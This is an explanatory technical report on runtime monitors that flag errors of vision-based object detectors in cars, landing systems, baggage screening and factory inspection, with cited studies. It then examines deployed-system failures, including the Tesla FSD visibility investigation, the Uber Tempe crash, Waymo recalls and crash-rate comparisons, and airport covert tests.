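When fog or a new scanner invalidates a conformal guarantee, the detector's output does not show it. A runtime monitor runs alongside the detector and checks for signs that the output is wrong. If it finds any, the system takes a precaution, such as slowing the car or sending the bag for a search.

### How a monitor works

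The simplest monitors check the image before the detector processes it. They can measure its brightness and noise, or look for water drops on the lens. Others use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder is usually bad at rebuilding images unlike those it was trained on, so a large difference between the original and the copy serves as a warning. SMIRK, an experimental pedestrian-braking system, uses this kind of monitor. Tesla's degradation detection system is a monitor used in cars on the road.

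Another design uses the detector's activations, the numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. A box monitor stores the lowest and highest value of each activation during correct detections in the training images. If one activation always lay between 0.2 and 0.9 and another between 1 and 3, the monitor would reject a new detection with values of 0.5 and 4.1, because the second is out of range. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) compares box monitors built with and without the training images that the network got wrong. Leaving those images out narrowed the ranges and raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%.

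Monitors can also use the detector's output. Warning signs include a low confidence score and disagreement between networks given the same image. In video, a box that disappears for one frame and then returns suggests a miss. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes monitors that compare the output with data from a second sensor. One runs the detector on images from two cameras and treats an object found in only one view as a possible miss in the other.

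Most of these methods produce a score, and the monitor rejects an image when the score crosses a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more of the detector's errors but also rejects more images that the detector handled correctly.

### After a rejection

A car has few good options when its monitor rejects an image. Ferreira and colleagues warn that handing control to the driver can be hazardous when the situation needs a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. Switching to a simpler control program works only if that program does not need the faulty perception. Slowing down is often the better first step. Going from 50 to 30 km/h cuts the stopping distance from about 21 metres to 9 and gives the detector more frames in which to find a pedestrian.

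False alarms limit even this mild response. If a monitor wrongly rejects 5% of good frames and the camera records ten a second, the car gets a false warning every two seconds on average. The designer could make the car respond only after five rejected frames in a row, but that takes about half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres.

Airport staff can open a rejected bag and search it, whatever made the image hard to judge, although they can search only a limited number of bags an hour. A factory has the most freedom, because a part can wait while an inspector X-rays it from another angle or tests it with ultrasound. Repeating the same scan would help less, since a crack that is barely visible from one direction will be barely visible again. A monitor with too many false alarms for a car may therefore still be useful in a factory.

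### Unfamiliar, uncertain and wrong

Many monitors flag unfamiliar images, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection, and others flag uncertain predictions. Safety depends on catching the detector's errors, and neither unfamiliarity nor uncertainty reliably indicates an error.

Guérin and colleagues illustrate this with a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Strongly brightening the photographs reduced its accuracy from 94% to 38%, but it still classified one of the brightened cats correctly. A monitor for unfamiliar images would probably have rejected that correct answer. The network also misclassified an unaltered photograph of a frog, which such a monitor should accept. On a street, a detector might find a pedestrian in a carnival costume absent from its training images, but miss a man in an ordinary dark coat half hidden by a parked van.

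They then calculated how many of a network's errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would catch. When the unfamiliar images showed objects from classes the network had never learned, this detector typically missed more than 7% of the errors. It did worse when the images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated.

Even the 7% makes the method look better than it is, because these tests contain so many unfamiliar images. Suppose a network misclassifies 7% of familiar images and every image from an unknown class. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of the 10,700 errors, or 93%. With the same 10,000 familiar images but only 100 from unknown classes, it catches 100 of 800 errors, or 12.5%.

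A monitor based on uncertainty can use the score of a person whom the detector rates at 0.45, but it has no score to use if the detector proposes no box for that person. The network can also give a confident answer on a normal-looking image without having picked up the features that its answers usually depend on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking for those features directly and discarding the prediction if they are absent. The European aviation regulator's guidance lists the network's internal representation as a target for monitoring, along with its input and output.

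### Measuring the gain and the cost

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested monitors for software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They call an image dangerous if the detector misses the runway or draws a false box. With n images in the test, they use three measures:

$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{\text{dangerous images rejected}}{n}$$

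$$\text{residual hazard} = \frac{\text{dangerous images accepted}}{n}$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \frac{\text{safe images rejected}}{n}$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test images are dangerous and that the monitor rejects 80 of these and 90 of the safe ones. As shares of the whole test set, the safety gain is 0.08, the residual hazard 0.02 and the availability cost 0.09. A safety gain of 0.08 here means that the monitor caught 80% of the dangerous images. The system uses the remaining 830 images, of which 20, or 2.4%, are dangerous, compared with 10% without the monitor.

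Any monitor can reduce the residual hazard by rejecting more images, so a useful baseline is to reject the same number at random. Rejecting 170 of the 1,000 images at random would catch about 17 dangerous ones, and this monitor catches nearly five times as many.

### Three monitors on a landing approach

Dario and colleagues trained a small YOLO detector on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the test images. They counted a box as correct only if its overlap (IoU) with the true one reached 0.7, which is stricter than usual.

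The study tested three monitors. The first used the aircraft's position and angle to check that it was inside the approach path the system was designed for. The second compared four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with their usual range in the training images. The third was a box monitor on the detector's activations. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's results, gives the safety gain from rejecting the same number of images at random.

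| Monitor | Images rejected | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position | 20.5% | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Activations | 10.6% | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| All three | 40.8% | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together the monitors nearly halved the residual hazard, from 0.202 to 0.105, but they did so by rejecting two images in five. Of the images they accepted, 17.7% were still dangerous, not much below the 20.2% without any monitor. Only the activation monitor did much better than chance. Dario and colleagues see the monitors as complementary because their separate gains nearly add up to the combined gain, but the same would be true of three monitors that rejected images at random. They acknowledge that the loss of availability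 is too great for safety-critical use.

Some of the position check's "safe" rejections are correct, because an aircraft outside the intended approach path should not rely on the software even if the detector happens to find the runway. These figures don't account for that.

The researchers also added blur, fog, noise and extra brightness to the images. Under strong noise, the monitor of image properties reduced the residual hazard to zero, but only by rejecting every image, which is sensible when the detector is wrong on 82% of them. But under the mildest noise, the detector was still right on 68% of the images, and the monitor rejected practically all of those too. The monitor was much weaker against blur like that of frosted glass. At medium strength, the detector made errors on 39% of the images, and the monitor caught fewer than a sixth of these.

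### A threshold for an unknown problem

Developers have to set a monitor's threshold before they know what will go wrong. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters, using 24 combinations of monitor, network and image dataset. They exposed each combination to nine problems, including blur, unknown classes and deliberate attacks, and compared thresholds tuned on different sets of images.

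Thresholds worked best when the tuning images included the problem that the monitor later faced. A developer who knew of the problem would normally have added such images to the detector's training already, so this result is of limited use against unforeseen problems. Adding images of the other eight problems to the tuning set worked no better than tuning on ordinary images alone, and by one measure it worked worse. The eight problems produced such widely spread scores that no single threshold suited the ninth.

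The rule for tuning the monitor's threshold also matters. When the researchers chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, the monitor rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments. If the type of problem the monitor will face is unknown, they recommend tuning on ordinary images and maximizing the geometric mean of the share of errors rejected and the share of correct answers accepted. A monitor that rejects everything scores zero on the second share, so this rule never selects it. The experiments used small photographs and networks that only name a single object, and the researchers have not yet repeated them with object detectors.

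Published results that tune and test a monitor on the same kind of problem are therefore likely to be too optimistic.

### Predicting that a person is missing

A monitor can also learn from examples of the detector's misses. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained one to recognize images in which the YOLOv8 detector had missed at least one person. It compares YOLOv8's activations with a description of the image from DINO, a general-purpose network trained on unlabelled images. Two small networks convert the activations and the description into lists of 64 numbers. Training makes the two lists point in similar directions when YOLOv8 finds everyone and in different directions when it misses someone. The monitor accepts an image if the cosine of the angle between the lists is above 0.843.

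The researchers set the monitor's threshold so that it wrongly rejected 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in all 2,693 everyday photographs from COCO, and 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted.

The detection rate rose from 64.3% to 84.5% because the monitor removed images with many misses, not because the detector found more people. The main results omit the share of images removed, but the two rates imply a minimum share of people in those images. If every person YOLOv8 found had been in an accepted image, the accepted images would have held 64.3/84.5, or 76%, of all the people. At least 24% were therefore in rejected images, and probably more, since an image with one missed person often shows others whom the detector found.

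The detector still missed 15.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, and these misses triggered no warning. Many people in COCO photographs are tiny or partly hidden, so this figure does not show how often a car would miss pedestrians on a crossing. But the monitor treats a missed spectator in a distant crowd the same as a missed child directly in front of the car. To use it in a braking system, its developers would have to retrain it on the misses that could lead to a collision.

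Three monitors that detected only unfamiliar activations raised the detection rate to at most 65.5%, but the comparison is uneven because they were not trained on examples of misses. A fairer comparison is with a monitor that learned from the same examples but used only DINO's description, which reached 69.1%. A monitor that used both sources but replaced the angle with an ordinary network reached 83.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining information about the detector with information about the image.

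The monitor helped less on other kinds of image. Across six collections, including cartoons, sketches and tattoos, the detection rate averaged 34.2% among accepted images, compared with 29.1% without the monitor. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for new kinds of image too, but its own results contradict this. One collection showed rain, snow and fog, which matter more to a car than cartoons do. The rate there rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, which removed about a sixth of the misses, compared with more than half on ordinary photographs.

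The monitor has to run DINO as well as YOLOv8 on each image, which takes time. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest checking only some of the frames in a video. If a car checked every fifth frame at ten frames a second, it would travel about 7 metres between checks at 50 km/h.

### Lidar over several frames

Perception often gets worse gradually, for example as a cyclist moves behind a van, so earlier frames might help a monitor recognize a miss. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested this with a lidar detector and 150 recorded street scenes. Their monitor summarizes the detector's activations in each frame with statistics such as the mean and maximum, and analyses four frames together, covering 1.5 seconds. A frame counts as an error if the detector misses any road user up to 50 metres ahead and within 5.5 metres of the car's centre line. This happened in 918 of 6,019 frames.

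The researchers compared monitors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen frame with a miss gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen frame without one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. The monitor's final network takes only 0.16 milliseconds to run on an ordinary processor, so the extra frames add almost no computing time.

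The improvement is small. At a threshold that caught 95% of the frames with misses, the monitor also flagged 75.9% of the good frames, compared with 81.8% for the single-frame version. It would give warnings in almost four frames out of five, and a car that slowed down for each warning would hardly ever drive normally. At a threshold that caught only half of the misses, the monitor still flagged 24% of the good frames.

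The detector's highest confidence score was worse than guessing at identifying frames with missed objects, with an AUROC of 0.436. Frames with misses tend to show more traffic, so they usually also contain an object the detector finds easily. Yatbaz and colleagues describe their monitor as a signal that needs little computation and can be combined with other evidence, and do not propose it as a safety mechanism by itself.

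### Uncertainty limits in rain and at a distance

Patel and Jung examined a monitor that rejects individual detections instead of whole frames. Four separately trained networks search the same lidar data for cars, and the system keeps a detection only if at least three of them find it. One measure of uncertainty is how much their boxes differ, which is 1 minus the average overlap between pairs of boxes. For example, if the overlaps among three boxes are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the uncertainty is 0.2. The other measure is 1 minus the average confidence of the four networks, counting zero for a network that found nothing.

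The monitor discards detections whose uncertainty is above a threshold, chosen to keep the average share of wrong detections below a limit. In one test, Patel and Jung chose a threshold in clear weather for a limit of 10% and then used it in rain. The share of wrong detections rose from about 9% to 17%, because the detector produced more wrong detections in rain and these were spread differently over the frames. Uncertainty separated correct from wrong detections as well in rain as in clear weather, with AUROCs of 0.856 and 0.844 respectively. A monitor's AUROC can therefore stay high even when its threshold no longer keeps the share of wrong detections below the limit.

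Thresholds also did not transfer between detectors. Networks trained on one dataset typically disagreed about correct detections by 0.23, and those trained on another by only 0.12. A threshold that was strict for the first set was lax for the second, where it accepted about 25% of wrong detections instead of 8%.

Some transferred thresholds met a limit of 1%, but they kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A threshold that discards every detection meets any such limit because no detections remain to be wrong, but it leaves the car with no information about the traffic. Patel and Jung therefore want a second limit, on missed cars. These results count each frame as an independent test, which overstates the evidence.

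If a threshold fails in rain, they suggest setting a separate one for rain, restricting where the car may drive, or adding a safeguard in a later stage such as tracking. A separate threshold works only if the car can reliably detect rain. If there are too few recordings to decide, they advise treating rain as unverified and collecting more recordings.

### Tampered laptops and production lines

A weapon detector recognizes only the kinds of weapon in its training images. Anomaly detection could in principle catch other dangerous items, because it flags anything unusual. It is hard to use on bags because travellers pack such different things that harmless bags are often unusual too.

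Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of a Dual Convolutional Neural Network Architecture for Object-wise Anomaly Detection*, narrowed the problem by first finding a familiar object and then checking it for tampering. They hid marzipan, screws, metal plates and knives in laptops, phones, toasters, irons, hairdryers and bottles, and packed these into bags. The first step found the objects reliably, with a mean average precision of 97.9 out of 100, but the second was right only 66% of the time at best. One network flagged 59% of the tampered objects and 28% of the harmless ones, while another flagged 77% of the tampered objects and 57% of the harmless ones. At an airport that scans 5,000 laptops a day, the first network would flag about 1,400 harmless ones for a search.

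Networks have improved much since 2019, so a new attempt would probably do better. But the test was easier than the real task in one respect, because the networks had learned from examples of tampered objects. Finding an object first seems to help, since the best accuracy on whole images was only 59%.

Little has been published on monitors in baggage screening and industrial inspection, though manufacturers may have unpublished results. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor for objects that move in a regular rhythm, as on a production line. It learns where an object should be at each moment and discards detections elsewhere. This removes false alarms, but the monitor can't catch a flaw the detector misses, because it only checks detections. Programs trained only on sound parts look for unknown flaws, but they usually do the inspection rather than monitor another detector, so a factory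 would need something else to warn of their misses.

Researchers could fill part of this gap with existing images. They could train a weapon detector on images from one scanner, run it with a monitor on images from another, and count how many of the detector's misses the monitor caught and how many harmless bags it rejected.

### Can one network check another?

Most monitors for vision systems are learned from data, often from the same images as the detector. Critics object that the same inputs may therefore make both fail, which would be a common-cause failure.

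The landing experiment supports them. Under the strongest noise, the detector made errors on 82% of the images, and the activation monitor caught only 6% of these errors. It also rejected 46% of the images the detector had handled correctly. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 13% of the errors. One likely reason is that the monitor checks the activations behind the boxes the detector draws, and there may be no box if noise hides the runway completely.

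A monitor can be useful even if its errors are not independent of the detector's. If a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100 and the monitor catches 80% of those misses, both miss 1 pedestrian in 500. A catch rate measured on the detector's actual misses already includes the effect of shared errors, but it holds only for the conditions tested. If fog raises the detector's miss rate to 20% and cuts the monitor's catch rate to 6%, both miss nearly 19 pedestrians in 100.

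Zimmermann and colleagues argue that two networks trained differently are less likely to make the same errors. In their design, an image that is new to either YOLOv8 or DINO should make the two lists of numbers diverge and trigger a warning. The results on ordinary photographs fit this argument, but the small gains on changed images suggest that the lists often stay close when they should diverge. The researchers also acknowledge that an attacker might design an image to fool both networks.

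A stronger approach is to give the monitor information that does not come from the camera. For example, a rule can compare the aircraft's position with the permitted approach path, and engineers can verify that rule by ordinary methods. In a car, if lidar detects something 20 metres ahead where the camera's detector has drawn no box, that is good evidence that the detector has missed an object, however normal the image looks. Such rules cannot replace vision, because a simple distance measurement does not distinguish a child from a traffic cone. They may also fail at the same time as the camera in heavy spray.

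Ferreira and colleagues note that keeping the monitor separate also lets a different team design it and lets developers change it without retraining the detector. If the monitor uses the detector's activations, however, retraining the detector changes those activations, and the monitor's boxes and threshold no longer fit. Somebody then has to rebuild the monitor and measure again how many of the new detector's misses it catches.

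## Deployed systems: crash investigations, recalls, covert tests and missed defects

Deployed systems encounter conditions that their tests did not include, and some of their failures leave detailed records. Investigators can often use a car's stored data to establish what the software detected in the seconds before a crash. Finding out how often such failures happen is much harder, because it requires counting the times the system worked and the misses that did no harm.

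### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's camera-only Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers, brakes and follows a route while the driver supervises. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor designed to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD on 17 October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes that happened after a Tesla using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. About 2.4 million vehicles had the system.

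By March 2026 the agency had identified nine such crashes, still with one death, and the number of vehicles under investigation had grown to 3.2 million. On 18 March it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes an investigation or presses for a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not recognize common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed more such crashes, and in each FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

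The detector and its monitor therefore failed together, as critics of camera-based monitors would predict. The driver could not make up for both failures, because drivers usually need a few seconds to resume control and a warning just before impact comes too late to help.

Tesla reported the fatal crash, which happened in November 2023, to the agency on 27 June 2024. The next day it began to develop an update to the monitor. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it. The analysis implies that the update would have made no difference in the other six. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

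There may also have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents.

### Radar, alerts and false braking

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the emails, test records and safety assessments behind it.

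The document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the document's title that it almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar detects what cameras miss. That may be right, but a title is weak evidence, and Electrek has criticized Tesla's decision to drop radar.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has defended the decision in messages to Electrek's editor. He accepted that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but wrote that no such radar existed at the time. He argued that ordinary radar now added more noise than useful signal, so a car would be safer without it. Electrek replies that suitable radars were already available. Musk's argument is reasonable for clear weather, when the camera image is good and a radar that mistakes a steel plate for an obstacle can make perception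 worse. It is weaker in fog or dust, when the camera image is poor and even a noisy radar may be the only sensor to detect a stopped car.

Tesla also said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon counting", a way of processing camera signals that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The agency has asked for the test results. Even if the method works as described, it might not help in fog, which scatters light from an object before it reaches the camera.

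Several of the agency's requests concern the balance between misses and false alarms. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the agency has asked for any studies behind the change. It has also asked how Tesla reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether this led to more misses. It wants the monitor's thresholds and its counts of correct and incorrect warnings too, so it could calculate the measures researchers use to evaluate monitors.

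On the day it sent these questions, the agency closed a separate investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard. Drivers notice false braking and complain about it, which gives manufacturers a strong commercial reason to reduce it. However, a monitor that gives no warning in fog attracts no complaints until somebody crashes.

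The agency also asked Tesla whether fifteen public statements imply more capability than the system has. In one of them, Tesla posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Such statements matter because FSD's safety depends on the driver's supervision, and the agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the cameras were impaired or that they had to intervene.

Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including those on the radar document, the individual crashes and false braking. In early December 2026 the investigation was still open, and the agency had not asked for a recall.

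### Nine crashes out of how many miles

The nine crashes establish one way the system fails, but not how often it does. If the cars had driven 10 million miles in glare, fog and dust with FSD engaged, nine known crashes would mean one per 1.1 million miles; if they had driven a billion, it would be one per 111 million. The agency has asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help, but most of those miles were in clear weather. A fair comparison with human drivers would also need their crash rate in the same conditions, since low sun blinds people too.

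Most of the nine crashes became known through a federal order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. A company whose cars transmit data after a crash will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, and may therefore look more dangerous. For this reason, these reports cannot be used to rank manufacturers.

Secrecy makes the reports even harder to interpret. Under American law, a company can ask the agency to keep business information confidential. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one of Tesla's responses has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary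 in live traffic lanes. Tesla had redacted the reasons. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in similarly redacted records. "Engaged" means only that the system was on. Without the redacted text, outsiders cannot tell whether the software missed something, reacted badly or had no chance to avoid the crash.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

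The fullest public account of a perception failure concerns a much older system, an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, and the car was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published the software's record of the last seconds before the crash.

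| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
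| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors first detected Herzberg when the car was about 110 metres away, travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). With a half-second reaction time and firm braking, it could have stopped in about 38 metres. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside marked crossings.

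Each change of class also disrupted the software's prediction of where Herzberg was going. The software estimated an object's path from its previous positions and from the usual goals of its class, such as a vehicle continuing along its lane. When the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and, with no history, treated the object as stationary. Each time it began to build a new history, the class changed again. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road throughout, but the software did not predict that she would enter the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

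The system then waited another second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms had been causing unnecessary braking, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. Firm braking from the start of the delay would not have stopped the car in time, but a rough calculation suggests it might have cut the speed at impact from 39 mph to about 20. Uber had also switched off the car's own emergency braking while its test software was driving. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking active and found that the car would have avoided the pedestrian in 17.

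This system would have scored almost perfectly on a detection metric that ignored class, because it had detected an object at Herzberg's position for more than five seconds. To catch this kind of failure, developers have to test the tracker and path prediction along with the detector, on continuous recordings.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, as she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. Uber's weak supervision of its operators and poor safety assessment contributed. The timings in the table come from the car's log, so they are not affected by hindsight, which can make warning signs look more obvious than they were. Uber's earlier crashes gave little warning. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes while driving themselves over the previous 18 months, but another vehicle had hit the Uber in 33 of them, so a crash count would have suggested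 that other drivers were the problem.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, using lidar and radar as well as cameras. It has repeatedly issued recalls, which are a manufacturer's formal notices of a safety defect, for its fleet. Because Waymo owns the taxis, it can usually correct their software remotely without taking them off the road.

The recalls differ in where the fault lay. A car may fail to detect something, detect it but fail to interpret it correctly, or interpret it correctly but respond wrongly. The last column of the table is an interpretation of the published descriptions.

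| Recall | What the taxis did | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Stopped for a school bus, then set off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out | Interpretation or action |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads | Action |
| June 2026 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | Recognition, action or both |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Interpretation in at least one case |
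| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand | Probably interpretation |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that, on flooded lanes, the car may slow but not stop after detecting water it may not be able to cross. A better water detector would therefore not have helped. Similarly, the taxis in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) had responded to the school bus before they moved off too early.

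The cause of the construction-zone incidents is less clear. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the taxis gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, did not recognize the construction zone, or both. The first is a planning fault and the second is a perception fault, so they need different remedies. The report's description does not specify how many incidents were due to each.

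The Washington Times (2026) reports at least 13 entries in the spring: one in the Phoenix area on 11 April, five there on 19 April and seven near San Francisco on 18 May, when the taxis drove between the cones of a lane closure. The clusters suggest that one confusing layout can mislead several cars in succession. Human drivers make such mistakes too, but a fleet running the same software can repeat one within hours, so the seven entries near San Francisco are not seven independent failures.

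Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving and recalled nearly 3,900 taxis, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The recall summary, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), gives 16 June as the start date of the software update. The update was meant to help the taxis avoid closed zones and recognize when they were inside one.

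The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The next day a taxi tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly on the shoulder. The taxi had evidently detected the police vehicles, since it steered around them, so it more likely failed by treating them as slow traffic to pass rather than as a closure.

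California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo then issued both November recalls, each covering all 4,488 taxis. For now, the remedy for closed lanes is to keep the taxis off freeways, which narrows their operational design domain. This fix is dependable because it does not require the perception software to improve. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for the hand signals.

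The 13 known entries in the spring fell within 38 days, and the 11 incidents in the autumn fell within 40. The June update therefore did not solve the problem. It could still have halved the rate of incidents per mile, because the fleet had grown, Waymo may have driven more freeway miles in the autumn, and the two counts may use different definitions.

### Waymo's crash rate against human drivers

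None of the closed-lane incidents in the November recall caused a collision or an injury, so they do not affect Waymo's crash rate, which is far lower than human drivers'. Rivers reports that in September 2026 the company put the reduction in serious crashes at 95%. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives earlier company figures of 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 91% fewer with serious injuries.

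Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo set out a method for comparing the company's driverless taxis with human drivers in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, using 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of January that year. The taxis had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 85% fewer with a suspected serious injury or a death. The largest reduction was in injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections, which fell by 96% (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%).

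For comparison, the researchers used police crash records and traffic estimates from the areas where Waymo operates. They kept only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The national average would be an unfair comparison because a taxi in central San Francisco meets more pedestrians and drives more slowly than a typical American car.

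One correction favours Waymo. The company has to report even minor crashes, while many human drivers never tell the police, so the researchers raised the human rate for crashes with injuries on the assumption that 32% go unreported. If there were no under-reporting at all, a reduction of 80% would shrink to about 71%:

$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.80}{1 - 0.32} \approx 0.71$$

The assumption therefore changes the size of the benefit but cannot account for it. The same is true of most other criticisms. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so the result does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. Waymo also chooses where it operates and can suspend service in bad weather. Its employees did the study, although the crash reports they used are public.

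Insurance claims provide a partial check. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims from 25.3 million miles of driverless travel with claims against human drivers in the same areas. They found two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected at the human drivers' rate. Such claims mostly concern crashes for which the insured driver may be at fault, so they reflect dangerous driving more closely than the crash counts do. Waymo staff took part in this study too, but they had no control over the insurer's claims data for human drivers.

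Together these results are good evidence that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. The 2025 study covers far too few miles to compare death rates, because at the national rate human drivers would have caused fewer than one death in its 56.7 million miles. It also excluded freeways, where the construction-zone failures happened. Its results therefore don't show how a taxi behaves between cones at 100 km/h, where one crash into a road crew could kill several people.

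### Covert tests at checkpoints

Airports can't count missed threats the way investigators count vehicle crashes, because attacks are extremely rare and a passenger who carries a knife through unnoticed has no reason to report it. Authorities therefore send staff through checkpoints disguised as passengers, with hidden weapons or dummy bombs. Unlike threat image projection, these covert tests also cover the steps before and after someone looks at the X-ray image.

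Few results of covert tests become public, and most of those that do are leaked. In 2007 *USA Today* reported that screeners had missed about 75% of simulated bombs and bomb parts in tests at Los Angeles, 60% at Chicago O'Hare and 20% at San Francisco. ABC News reported in 2015 that inspectors from the Department of Homeland Security had got prohibited items through in 67 of 70 attempts. When the inspectors repeated the tests two years later, ABC reported that screeners failed around 80% of the time. In Germany, *Bild am Sonntag* reported in 2014 that European Commission inspectors had succeeded in about half of their attempts at Frankfurt.

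Screeners detected three of 70 attempts in the 2015 tests. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is roughly 1% to 12%, so chance does not explain the low result. The bigger problem is that the testers know the procedures and look for weak points, as a well-informed attacker would, so their success rate may be much higher than an ordinary smuggler's. The tests also included items carried on the body, which never pass through a baggage scanner. The overall result therefore cannot be used to calculate the miss rate of X-ray screening, let alone that of its software.

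The apparent improvement from 95% to 80% is equally hard to interpret. The second figure came from an unnamed source, and the testers may have used different items and methods. Leaks are also selective, since a test that screeners passed is less newsworthy. Publishing the results in full would solve this problem but would show attackers which methods work.

Official audits avoid some of these distortions, because auditors can read the secret results and publish their conclusions without the details. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how TSA used its own covert tests. Since 2015 TSA's testers had submitted nine security weaknesses to a formal process for fixing them, but by September 2018 the process had not fully resolved any of them. An outsider who sees a high failure rate therefore cannot assume that anyone has since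 corrected the cause.

### Detection software in service

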